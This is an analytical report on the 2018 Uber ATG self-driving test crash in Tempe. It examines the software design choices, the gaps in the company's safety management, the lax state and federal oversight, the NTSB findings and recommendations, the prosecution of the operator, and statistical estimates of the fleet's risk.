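Most of what failed was either a deliberate choice or a known condition of testing on city streets.

| What failed | How it arose | What ATG knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS discarded past positions when a classification changed | Design choice | It knew the rule; no public evidence shows whether anyone had seen it cause trouble |
| The ADS did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | Design choice | Operators met jaywalkers and trained for them |
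| The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Gap in the design, according to the NTSB | Anonymous employees describe general trouble with pedestrians; no earlier case like hers is public |
| The ADS delayed emergency braking by a second, without an alert | Design choice | ATG introduced the delay to avoid false alarms |
| The ADS would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Design choice | ATG relied on the operator instead |
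| Volvo's warning and AEB were off | Design choice | ATG and Volvo arranged it together |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Her own conduct | Her conduct was apparently unknown to managers, but ATG had caught 18 others breaking the phone policy |

Jaywalking is the clearest case of a condition that staff already knew about but the software did not account for. The company's training prepared staff for it. The NTSB's final report says in one place that operators "routinely" encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the ADS was driving, and in another that they "occasionally" did. Even "occasionally" implies many encounters over 50,000 laps, since one jaywalker in every hundred laps would mean 500 on that loop alone.

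These encounters may have seemed reassuring. The ADS could predict the path of a jaywalker it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and operators could take over when it failed to. The full weakness would have shown only in the unusual case where the classification kept changing, the car was going fast and the operator was looking elsewhere. ATG could have found the weakness without such a case by reviewing its recordings for people whose classification changed as they crossed.

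Anonymous employees say that engineers knew about more of these problems. All seven who spoke to Business Insider said the software was known to have trouble recognising a wide range of objects, including pedestrians, or predicting their paths. According to an email the outlet saw, the software could not always determine how to respond when something partly blocked its lane, which was the situation 1.5 seconds before the impact. The employees spoke after the crash, and trouble with pedestrians could describe any self-driving system of the period, so their accounts don't show that anyone had identified the particular fault that killed Herzberg.

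Action suppression should have left a clearer record. The ADS logged when the delay began and ended on the night of the crash, so ATG could presumably have counted earlier cases and checked how many involved real hazards. That count would have helped show whether ATG's worry about false alarms was justified and how often the car was relying on a person to brake, but the NTSB does not give one.

Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated the difficulty of the operators' task, according to Streetsblog. ATG could have estimated part of that difficulty in advance. Under its own braking limits, a car at 45 mph needed more than two seconds' warning to stop, and without that warning the operator had to notice the danger unaided. The NTSB concluded that ATG had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The public record does not show that anyone there had worked out how the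 braking limits, the delay and the disabled AEB would together affect a person crossing in front of the car.

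## Why the warnings did not change the testing

Nobody at ATG worked solely on assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Operators logged problems, supervisors heard about some of them, and engineers used them to improve the software, but the cars kept driving in the meantime. Arizona officials had the power to stop the tests but did not require ATG to explain how it kept the tests safe.

### How a warning travelled through ATG

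Most warnings about the ADS started with operators. According to the NTSB's operations report, operators tagged errors and near misses on the tablet, completed driving reports for the engineers, and gave feedback on the system's performance. At the end of each shift, a supervisor debriefed them, usually for 10 to 15 minutes.

The debriefs left little time for each problem. Tempe's ten teams each had about 25 operators and one or two supervisors. An operator who drove for three hours at 19 mph covered 57 miles. The cars were averaging less than 13 miles per intervention, so that operator would typically have taken over more than four times, or 19 times at one takeover every three miles. It is unclear how supervisors ran the debriefs, but if a whole team attended together, each operator had about half a minute, and a supervisor could have heard about little beyond the worst events of the shift.

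ATG therefore had to get most of its information from the tablet and the cars' logs. It could use the tablet's "Critical" icon to pick out the dangerous cases. If there was still one critical intervention every 196 miles in early 2018, as in March 2017, a fleet driving 10,000 miles a day would have had about 50 daily. At 15 minutes each, two people could have reviewed them all. The workload alone doesn't explain why, as Miller complained, senior managers left the logs of serious incidents unreviewed for days or weeks.

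Even a warning that reached the engineers might not change the testing. The Tempe centre existed to test the ADS and supply data for improving it, so errors were useful results. ATG relied on the operator to keep them harmless until a fix was ready. For example, it trained operators for jaywalking but did not design the software to expect it. Many technical warnings probably went no further than staff who understood the problem and thought the operator would handle it. After the crash, ATG's internal reviewers recommended that software should consistently have to pass track tests before going on the road, so some had presumably gone on the road without passing them.

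Colleagues reported an operator's conduct separately, to a supervisor who could check the video and start disciplinary action. The outcome usually affected only that operator. ATG dismissed or retrained each of the 18 operators it caught breaking its phone policy, but the NTSB describes no wider review of whether people working alone could stay attentive.

Some warnings did reach managers. Employees objected to solo driving, according to the New York Times's unnamed sources, but ATG kept operators working alone. These objections are better evidence of how managers handled bad news than Miller's email is, because managers had months to respond to the objections and only days to respond to him. It was only after the crash that ATG introduced a procedure for any employee to report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

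### A safety manager with another job

ATG had a technical System Safety team, and Uber had a separate safety team for its ride business. But ATG had no division for operational safety, which covers matters such as how operators work and when cars should stay off the road. It gave a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, according to the NTSB's final report.

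At ATG, one person ran operations and managed safety, which created a conflict of interest. That person had to keep the test cars running and decide whether a safety objection justified taking them off the road. The operations department also included the training and operational safety teams. The NTSB does not describe a particular decision in which the two roles clashed, so the evidence shows a poor structure but not how much harm it did.

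ATG also had no formal safety plan or standard operating procedure setting out who should assess risks. According to the operations report, Uber's eight corporate "norms" guided safety instead. They included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", and none mentioned safety. A supervisor could not have used them to decide whether a near miss was serious enough to halt testing.

The NTSB compared ATG with the model of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide procedure for finding, assessing, controlling and reviewing risks. The model comes from aviation and has four parts, and the agency found ATG deficient in all of them.

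| Part of an SMS | Purpose | What the NTSB found at ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, procedures and responsibilities | No corporate safety plan, and policies that managers applied inconsistently |
| Safety risk management | Decides when the company needs new or different safeguards | Too few backups for the known limits of the ADS |
| Safety assurance | Checks that safeguards work and looks for new risks | Little checking of operators, although every car had a camera |
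| Safety promotion | Uses training and communication to build a safety culture | Policies that operators did not sign individually, and supervisors who enforced some of them only sporadically |

The NTSB's main example of an inconsistent policy was drug testing. ATG's rules required a test after a crash, but no one in management asked the operator to take one, even though a supervisor reached the scene on Mill Avenue soon after Herzberg's death. This lapse and the missing pre-employment test are evidence of ATG's habits, but neither contributed to the crash.

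The gap in risk management mattered more. ATG had reasons for cutting the crew to one person and for delaying emergency braking, and it apparently made the two changes within weeks of each other. The NTSB does not report that ATG assessed the risk of both together, which would have meant considering what happens when the software waits for a human to brake and the only human in the car is looking at a tablet.

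ATG collected safety data that it could not use to judge risk. It did not record video checks that found nothing, so it could not tell whether its 18 cases of phone use came from 50 checks or 5,000, and therefore whether phone use was common or rare. The intervention rate had a similar weakness. No published account mentions a rate at which ATG would have cut back testing, and the cars stayed on the road while it struggled to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention.

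This part of the NTSB's case warrants caution, because investigators looking into a death tend to find gaps in any company's procedures, and the agency did not compare ATG's safety organisation with Waymo's or Cruise's. ATG also later estimated that an SMS would take four or five years to build, so one begun at its founding in 2015 might have been unfinished in March 2018. But ATG could have counted its video checks, or appointed a dedicated safety manager, within weeks.

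### The reported pressure to keep driving

ATG's leaders also had reasons to avoid a pause. Most of the evidence comes from the March 2018 New York Times article. Autofile's *Uber had issues prior to crash* (2018) reports that the article drew on company documents and two people who were not permitted to speak publicly. Summaries of the article do not always make clear which claim came from which source.

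The best-supported explanation is the planned visit of Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. He was due in Arizona in April 2018, and company documents called the trip "Milestone 1: Confidence", according to a passage quoted by Mother Jones. ATG's leaders in the Phoenix area wanted to give him a ride without a glitch. The passage does not cite the documents for this, but the milestone's name is consistent with it. Khosrowshahi later cancelled the visit, and Uber said the cancellation had nothing to do with the crash, Morris reported. Either way, ATG could not have given him the ride in April, because it had halted all road testing.

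ATG also aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. Morris describes a plan to launch the service in Arizona by December, while Mother Jones mentions a less ambitious plan to apply for a licence that month. Neither account says whether the goal came from a document or a person. The ATG document on ride comfort seen by Business Insider had a similar deadline, which is separate evidence that ATG was working towards an end-of-year target.

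ATG's last known results were far from its goal of running cars with nobody at the wheel by December. At the March 2017 rate, the fleet needed about 50 critical interventions a day, and a car without an operator would have no one to make them. Stopping the cars to investigate each near miss would have made the deadline harder to meet.

Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving project, according to Jalopnik's summary of the Times article. No source is given for this, but it would help explain why the visit mattered so much to ATG's managers. An employee who feared for the unit's future had a reason to keep bad news from the chief executive, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

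The only direct evidence of pressure to cover more miles is Ryan Kelley's complaint that some managers pressed him to drive further. ATG wanted solo operators partly so that it could run more cars, and Uber publicised its second million miles. Both suggest that the company valued distance, but no published document sets a mileage target.

Much of that distance was repetitive. The cars drove the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, which comes to 560,000 miles, or roughly a fifth of the nearly 3 million miles the fleet had probably driven by the time of the crash. Repetition has some value, since traffic changes and engineers have to retest each version of the software. Still, the last lap added as much to the total mileage as the first, and the number of laps supports Miller's suspicion that the cars were collecting more data than the engineers needed.

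The operator in the crash told investigators that ATG's decision to cut its crews coincided with the arrival of the new chief executive, Khosrowshahi, and "seemed to be more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology" (Hawkins, 2019, *Serious safety lapses led to Uber's fatal self-driving crash, new documents suggest*). Uber replied that it had made the decision before he joined. The operator had a reason to shift blame and was not in a position to know who had decided. But ATG described the change to the NTSB as an operational decision, which partly supports her.

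These pressures help explain why managers might have discounted a warning. But no document or named witness links any of these pressures to a particular warning that ATG rejected, so they are weaker evidence than the gaps in ATG's safety organisation.

### Why nobody outside stepped in

The NTSB found that Arizona's 2015 executive order set only one requirement for operating an automated driving system, that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct the vehicle if necessary. Companies did not have to apply before testing or report disengagements. The order also set up an oversight committee in the governor's office, but the committee's task was to advise on "how best to advance the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles".

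On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor issued a new order. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met certain basic conditions, but the state had no process for checking these declarations. Cars with an operator inside had to follow only the laws and rules for ordinary traffic. ATG always had an operator in the car, so it did not file a declaration.

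Wakabayashi quotes a company document that gives the weather and a "favorable regulatory environment" as reasons for testing around Phoenix. In California, by contrast, regulators had been able to stop Uber's San Francisco trial within weeks because the company had no permit.

Arizona had the legal power to act. The 2015 order allowed the head of the state's transport department to make further rules, and on 26 March 2018, eight days after the crash, the governor had the department suspend ATG's tests. Officials also had some public warnings. The leaked takeover figures had appeared a year earlier, and in the same month one of Uber's self-driving cars flipped onto its side in Arizona, though Tempe police found that the Uber was not at fault, according to Morris. The state could have asked questions at any time, but it had given no official that job.

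A reporting rule like California's might not have helped much, because the reports are annual and companies count disengagements differently. The NTSB also cites Koopman and Osyk (2019), who criticised the rule because a developer could report fewer disengagements by leaving the software in control longer in risky situations. An application process would have been more useful if it had required ATG to explain, before testing began, how it would keep operators attentive.

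The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no standards for automated driving systems or automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but these were voluntary and the agency did not evaluate them. Its guidance encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring drivers' attention was "reasonable and appropriate", but did not ask them to do it.

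In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, testimony prepared for a Senate committee, then NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) said that NHTSA traditionally oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers, but that the computer and the operator share the driving in a test car. Each regulator could therefore regard part of the problem as the other's responsibility.

### The probable cause and the dispute over it

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the ADS "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing failures at ATG:

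- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

The agency called all three a consequence of Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" as factors.

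Putting the operator first is justified because her inattention was the failure closest to the crash and she knew the rule against phones. ATG's weaknesses made such a lapse more likely, but she chose to stream a show.

Critics such as Visual Expert see a contradiction in blaming the operator for a typical lapse, as the first sentence of the probable cause does, and they can cite the rest of the report. The agency wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and it focused mostly on the company. Of its 19 findings, two concern the operator's inattention and seven criticise ATG's design or management. None of its recommendations were addressed to operators.

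The order seems to have been settled before the board voted to adopt the report, since a draft of Sumwalt's testimony written before the vote already named the operator first. The draft referred to ATG's poor oversight of "the vehicle operator", while the adopted text refers to "vehicle operators". The plural is more accurate because ATG's oversight was weak for all of them. The wording has limited legal effect, since federal law bars using an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident.

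Uber acknowledged that it had no formal safety plan but argued that its policies, procedures and engineering practices could together be considered one, according to Hawkins. If its safeguards had been adequate, the operator's breach of the rules would explain more of the crash. Uber did have safeguards, including training, limits on driving hours and a ban on phones, and no federal rule required a formal plan. But these rules made no one responsible for checking whether operators followed them or whether they were enough. ATG told investigators that its video checks were infrequent.

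Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, agreed with the findings but went further in a separate statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and attributed automation complacency to ATG's managers as well as the operator. In his account, the managers dropped the second operator partly because the car was "performing as well or better than expected".

Landsberg gives no source for that description, and it conflicts with company documents reported by the New York Times. Those documents showed ATG struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention. ATG gave the NTSB two reasons, simpler tagging and more cars on the road, and neither implies that the software was exceeding expectations. Managers may have been complacent about the operators' attention, but they had little reason to be confident in the software, given the takeover figures.

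The NTSB does not cite those figures in its analysis or findings, where it discusses disengagement counts only as part of California's rules. It does not mention Miller's email either, although The Information had published it 11 months before the board adopted the report. The agency based its criticism of ATG's safety culture on the company's structure, its policies and its enforcement of them. That evidence and the email support each other, since they came from different sources and both describe a company that was slow to check on known risks. But the NTSB did not establish what Meyhofer, Thomason or the other recipients did with the email in the five days before Herzberg died.

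## What changed after the death

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume for nine months. It reviewed its own practices, commissioned an outside review, and made most of the changes that Miller and other employees had wanted. The criminal courts punished only the operator. Four of the NTSB's six recommendations were still open in April 2026.

### The reforms beside the warnings

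The NTSB's final report describes the programme that ATG restarted in December 2018. Nearly every reform addressed a problem that people at ATG had known about or raised before the crash.

| Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Employees objected to solo driving, and Miller asked for two people in each car | Two "mission specialists" per car, one to watch the road and take over, the other to log events and act as a second lookout |
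| ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy but seldom checked the video | A camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Miller wanted anyone on the project to be able to ground the fleet | "Concern reporting", through which any employee can ask for testing to stop |
| The head of operations also managed safety | A separate safety department under a new, experienced head |
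| Operators could drive for up to ten hours a day | At most four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two |
| Operators met jaywalkers, but the ADS did not expect them | The ADS can predict that a person will cross away from a crosswalk, and it keeps earlier positions when a classification changes |
| The ADS delayed emergency braking by a second | No delay, and emergency braking even when it can only soften a crash |
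| Volvo's collision warning and AEB were off while the ADS drove | Both stay on |

Some of these changes took engineering work. To keep Volvo's systems running, ATG had to move its radars to another frequency and agree with Volvo on which system would control the brakes if both applied them. It removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the delay and checking the effect. Other changes, such as putting a second person back in the car or giving safety its own manager, mainly took money and a decision to make them.

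The new attention monitor would almost certainly have sounded during the operator's 26.5-second look on the first lap on the night of the crash, and her supervisor would have received a report. It might not have helped during her last glance, which lasted about five seconds, because a chime after "several seconds" would have left her little time to react. Shorter glances are harder to catch, and 16 of the 23 times she looked down in the last three minutes or so lasted less than three seconds. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page updated in April 2026, the NTSB asks for driver monitoring in cars sold to the public that also warns about short glances that add up over time.

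Concern reporting gave employees less power than Miller had proposed. They could request a halt, but the decision was presumably left to a manager. Miller had also complained that serious incidents were reviewed too slowly, and the NTSB's analysis of the reforms mentions no deadline for such reviews.

ATG addressed the conflict of interest more directly by moving the training and operational safety teams from the operations department into the new safety department and making them independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It also began to build a safety management system (SMS). The NTSB concluded that the plan for an SMS, together with the new oversight of operators, "begins to address" the deficiencies behind the crash.

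### ATG's simulation of the crash

ATG also simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018, using the surroundings on Mill Avenue and Herzberg's known positions. In the simulation, the software classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, and the car did not hit her. Even within the braking limits of March 2018, the car could have stopped short of her if it had started braking about two seconds before the impact.

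A simulation like this is a reasonable way to check that engineers have fixed a known fault. It is much weaker evidence that the new software would have handled the encounter with Herzberg if the engineers hadn't known about it in advance. ATG's engineers had six months after the crash to work on the software, and they knew exactly which scenario it had to handle. Volvo varied Herzberg's speed and angle in its simulation, but the NTSB reports only one scenario from ATG.

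The significance of the simulation result also depends heavily on the input ATG used. The March software failed because it kept changing its classification of a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. The new software solved that problem if ATG replayed the car's original sensor data, but if the simulator generated a clean image of a pedestrian, the software had an easier task than the car did that night. The NTSB's description doesn't make clear which input ATG used.

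The evidence on false alarms is also incomplete. Software that brakes sooner and for more kinds of hazard may brake more often when there is no hazard, and ATG said it had introduced the delay to avoid this. ATG reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph. The simulated car was going about 44 mph, and ATG had no road experience with the new settings at that speed.

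The NTSB does not say that it repeated ATG's simulation. It cites the result alongside Volvo's simulation and the outside tests of Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and concludes that some of the changes "could have directly affected the outcome". The outside tests support the decision to leave Volvo's system on, but the only evidence about ATG's software is the company's own account.

### One mile at 25 mph

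ATG's cars returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near the company's headquarters in Pittsburgh. When the NTSB adopted its report 11 months later, the cars were still limited to that loop and to 25 mph.

The lower speed was probably as important as any change to the software. ATG raised its limit on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³, which lets the brakes reach full force sooner. If ATG kept its deceleration limit of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 44.6 mph would stop in about 32 metres instead of 42, and one travelling at 25 mph would stop in about 11 metres. A pedestrian hit at the lower speed is also more likely to survive.

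The other reforms are hard to judge because the loop was so small. Uber's cars had been driving about 10,000 miles a day across several cities. Now they circled a single mile of slow streets, where a year without a serious crash would have been likely even without a second operator. The loop also had few of the conditions that had made Tempe dangerous, such as fast roads and long uneventful stretches.

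Pennsylvania's transport department had no guidance on automated vehicles when ATG tested in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published some in July 2018, and members of its task force told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Permits were voluntary, but a company that wanted one had to describe how it dealt with tired or inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, it needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for the one operator. ATG used two people even at 25 mph, which was more than the guidance required. All six companies testing in the state had obtained permits by the time of the NTSB's report, after the department had sent every application back for more information.

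Uber later sold its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer. ATG had expected to complete its safety management system by 2024. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB writes that the system "would have addressed" the risks it had identified, which suggests that ATG never finished it.

### The criminal cases

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Meyer (2019). The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the question of criminal charges to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest.

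On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote to her counterpart in Maricopa County that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Uber was no longer a potential defendant. This removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case.

Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so it is impossible to say how she weighed ATG's supervision of its operators or whether she considered Miller's email, which had been public for three months. She also made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on ATG's safety culture. The decision does not contradict those findings, since a company can manage risk badly without committing a provable crime. Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death* reports that the letter also cast doubt on the accuracy of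 the collision video. This mattered for the operator because the video is misleadingly dark, which makes her failure to see Herzberg look more excusable.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. Instead of going to trial, she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 under an agreement with prosecutors (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Associated Press). Judge David Garbarino of the Maricopa County Superior Court accepted the agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

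Because of the plea, no jury tested her defence. According to Fox News, her lawyers argued in court that while the television show played, she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used. If so, her distraction was partly related to her job, and Uber would bear more of the blame for giving a lone operator messages to read. But this is hard to reconcile with her earlier statement to the NTSB that she had used neither of her phones before calling 911, although on either account she was not watching the road.

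*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. It classes the car as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, at which the system drives and a person takes over when prompted. The NTSB regarded ATG's system as an attempt at Level 4, which would need no human backup within its limits. Neither classification determines what Vasquez owed other road users, because the ADS was unfinished and her job was to watch it the whole time. She also didn't need to react instantly, since the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds. The article's question is a stronger criticism of ATG, which knew that people are bad at this kind of monitoring and left her to do it alone.

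No court has ruled on whether ATG's managers were negligent or how they should have responded to the warnings they received. The only person convicted over Herzberg's death had no say in the crew size or brake design.

### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. On 11 December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent six of them to four organisations, with a request for replies within 90 days. It has classified the responses as follows:

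| Recommendation | Addressed to | Action requested | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment if they test on public roads | Open, unacceptable response (April 2026) |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how developers monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response (April 2026) |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response (April 2026) |
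| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response (April 2026) |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such a process | Closed, acceptable action (December 2020) |
| H-19-52 | ATG | Complete its SMS | Closed (April 2024) |

The two closed recommendations achieved less than their status suggests. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators represents state officials and can only encourage them to act, so it could satisfy the NTSB without any state changing its rules. In February 2021, the NTSB still rated the progress of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) on its safety management system as acceptable. The NTSB closed that recommendation three years later, after ATG had been sold, and its summary doesn't include a final classification.

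NHTSA replied on 6 March 2020, within the 90 days, and declined to do what the NTSB had asked. James Owens, its acting administrator, wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the safety information in a self-assessment. In the meantime, NHTSA (2020) considered voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement and asked the NTSB to class its response as acceptable, but the NTSB refused. NHTSA's undated list of recommendations also shows both as open.

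NHTSA's argument against evaluating the reports has some merit. Regulators had no agreed test of how well an ADS should recognise a pedestrian, and approving a report without one could give the public false confidence. But the NTSB had already acknowledged that such tests might not exist and proposed that NHTSA judge each developer's safeguards as a whole. For example, NHTSA could ask how a company would detect an operator watching television without needing a technical standard for perception.

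The argument is weaker against the request to make the reports compulsory, because a company can describe its safeguards before anyone agrees on how to grade them. Under the voluntary system, only 16 developers had submitted a self-assessment by the time of the NTSB's report, while 62 held permits to test in California. ATG submitted its own in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

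The agencies also disagreed about how carefully companies prepare before they test. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, the NTSB called NHTSA's belief that developers first carry out a rigorous safety analysis "probably unrealistic". Besides Tempe, it cited a minor crash involving a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas. The shuttle's operating company had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take control, but investigators found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. The example is a reason not to rely on companies' statements, including compulsory ones, unless somebody checks them.

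Arizona had made no changes to its testing requirements by November 2019, and other developers could still test there as ATG had done. When the NTSB adopted its report, board member Jennifer Homendy said there was "a major failing on the federal government's part — and the state of Arizona", according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. More than six years after writing to the governor, the NTSB still listed the state's response as awaited.

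Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, noted that Uber was now working on a safety management system and asked other developers whether they were too. "You do not have to have the crash first", he told them, as quoted by Transport Topics. In his prepared testimony to the Senate, he said he was still concerned about the safety culture of the "numerous other developers" doing similar tests, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

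### What a regulator would learn today

A federal order, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, now requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles if the crashes meet certain criteria. It would apply to a company testing as ATG did, but it does not cover takeovers that prevent a crash. The state rules in the table are those the NTSB described in 2019.

| Event | Federal crash-reporting order | California's testing rules | Arizona's order of March 2018 |
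|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes over and the car hits nothing | Not covered | Annual disengagement report | Not covered |
| Near miss without a takeover | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Minor crash while the ADS is driving | Covered if it meets the criteria | Crash report | No special report |

The federal order depends on companies knowing about their crashes. The NTSB has found this to be a weakness for partly automated cars sold to the public, since Ford had no way to learn about two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that met the criteria. It would be a smaller problem for a test fleet with paid operators and detailed logs. Under such a rule, ATG might have reported many of the 37 events in its records to NHTSA, but most were collisions in which someone else ran into the test car. ATG might not have reported the cars damaged in February 2018 at all if, as seems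 likely, employees were driving many of them by hand.

Of the three states the NTSB examined, only California had rules that, as the agency describes them, would have brought Uber's takeovers to a regulator's notice. The state was still collecting these figures for 2025, as the Consumer Watchdog comparison shows. But even under such a rule, the incident in which a car drove along a Pittsburgh sidewalk could have appeared months later as one disengagement among thousands in an annual report. The case in which another driver swerved to avoid an Uber car would not have appeared if the operator did not take over.

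None of these reporting rules would have revealed that ATG had cut its crews or that supervisors rarely checked the video. A regulator would learn this from an application that companies must submit before testing. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance asked for that information, and the NTSB wanted Arizona to require it. As of April 2026, according to the NTSB, many states had no such requirements and the federal government had no rules on how companies must manage the risks of testing on public roads.

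## Whether the signals could have foretold a fatal crash

Even with all of ATG's records, a regulator in March 2018 would still have had to judge whether somebody was likely to die. For each warning, it is necessary to ask separately whether it showed a raised risk to the public, whether it pointed to the kind of failure that killed Herzberg, and whether acting on it would have prevented her death. A ban on all testing would have prevented the death regardless of which warning prompted the ban, so the fair test is whether a proportionate response would have done so, such as checking more video after catching operators on their phones.

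### The statistics of one death

In January 2018, a joint press release by Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia, reprinted in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber’s AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles* (2018), gave a total of more than 2 million autonomous miles, which may include miles driven by Uber's trucks. At about 10,000 miles a day, the fleet would have reached 2.7 to 2.9 million miles by 18 March, depending on whether the count starts from the release or from Uber's announcement in December. A round figure of 3 million is close enough for the calculations here.

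On American roads, about 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, fleets that each drove 3 million miles, as Uber's did, would average 0.033 deaths, or about one death for every 30 fleets.

The fleet had killed nobody before 18 March, but that was weak evidence that it was safe. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number. Over 3 million miles, that chance is 97 per cent for a fleet as safe as the average driver, 72 per cent for one ten times as dangerous, and 37 per cent for one 30 times as dangerous.

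The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quoted RAND's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 10,000 miles a day, Uber's fleet would have taken 75 years.

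Experts knew this before the crash. When Uber announced its first million miles, Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and automation at Duke University, was unimpressed and cited RAND's figure, Government Technology reported.

After the crash, Uber's record was one death in 3 million miles, equivalent to 33 per 100 million, or 30 times the national rate. With only one death, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fleet's true rate runs from 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, which just includes the national rate. Uber stopped the tests because of the death, so the mileage wasn't fixed in advance. Allowing for this lowers the top of the range to 123 and leaves the bottom unchanged. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes highway driving, while Uber kept its test cars off highways.

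Some engineers claimed far more certainty. Bishop (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, another message in the same discussion, said the data all but ruled out the possibility that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers. The percentages in the message match the chance of two or more deaths in 485,000 miles, the distance Smith had given for all driverless testing in California in 2017. Uber had one death in about six times that distance, which gives a corresponding confidence of about 97 per cent.

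Even that is too high, because people chose Uber's fleet for the calculation after it had killed someone. Waymo had reported 3 million miles by May 2017. Two fleets as safe as the average driver would have had a 6 per cent chance of at least one death in 6 million combined miles, and testing by other companies raised the chance further. The death is some evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous than ordinary drivers, but the main evidence for that has to come from how ATG ran its tests.

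### What each warning showed

| Warning | Raised risk? | This kind of failure? | Would a proportionate response have prevented the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate | Yes, but not by how much | Only that safety depended on the operators | Probably, if ATG had kept two operators until the rate improved |
| Minor collisions | Barely | No, with one possible exception | Probably not |
| Phone-policy breaches | Yes | Yes, for the operator's part in it | Probably, through regular checks or an alarm |
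| Cut to one operator | Yes | Yes, for the operator's part in it | More likely than not |
| Miller's email | Yes | Partly | Only if ATG had acted within five days |

To forecast deaths from the takeover rate, ATG would also have needed to know the share of critical situations that operators missed and the share of those misses that killed someone. At 10,000 miles a day and one critical intervention every 196 miles, as in March 2017, the fleet would have met about 18,600 critical situations a year. If operators missed one in 100, and one miss in 100 was fatal, the cars would kill about two people a year. If both shares were one in 1,000, the cars would kill one person in about 54 years, about half the rate for average drivers covering the same distance. These shares are invented, but ATG could not have chosen between them from the takeover rate alone.

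ATG did know some of what would determine how deadly a collision with a pedestrian would be, since its cars were SUVs and drove at up to 45 mph. *Death By Uber 4*, an essay by Green on the Visual Expert website, cites estimates that SUVs and similar vehicles are between 50 and 340 per cent more likely than ordinary cars to kill a pedestrian they hit, after adjusting for speed.

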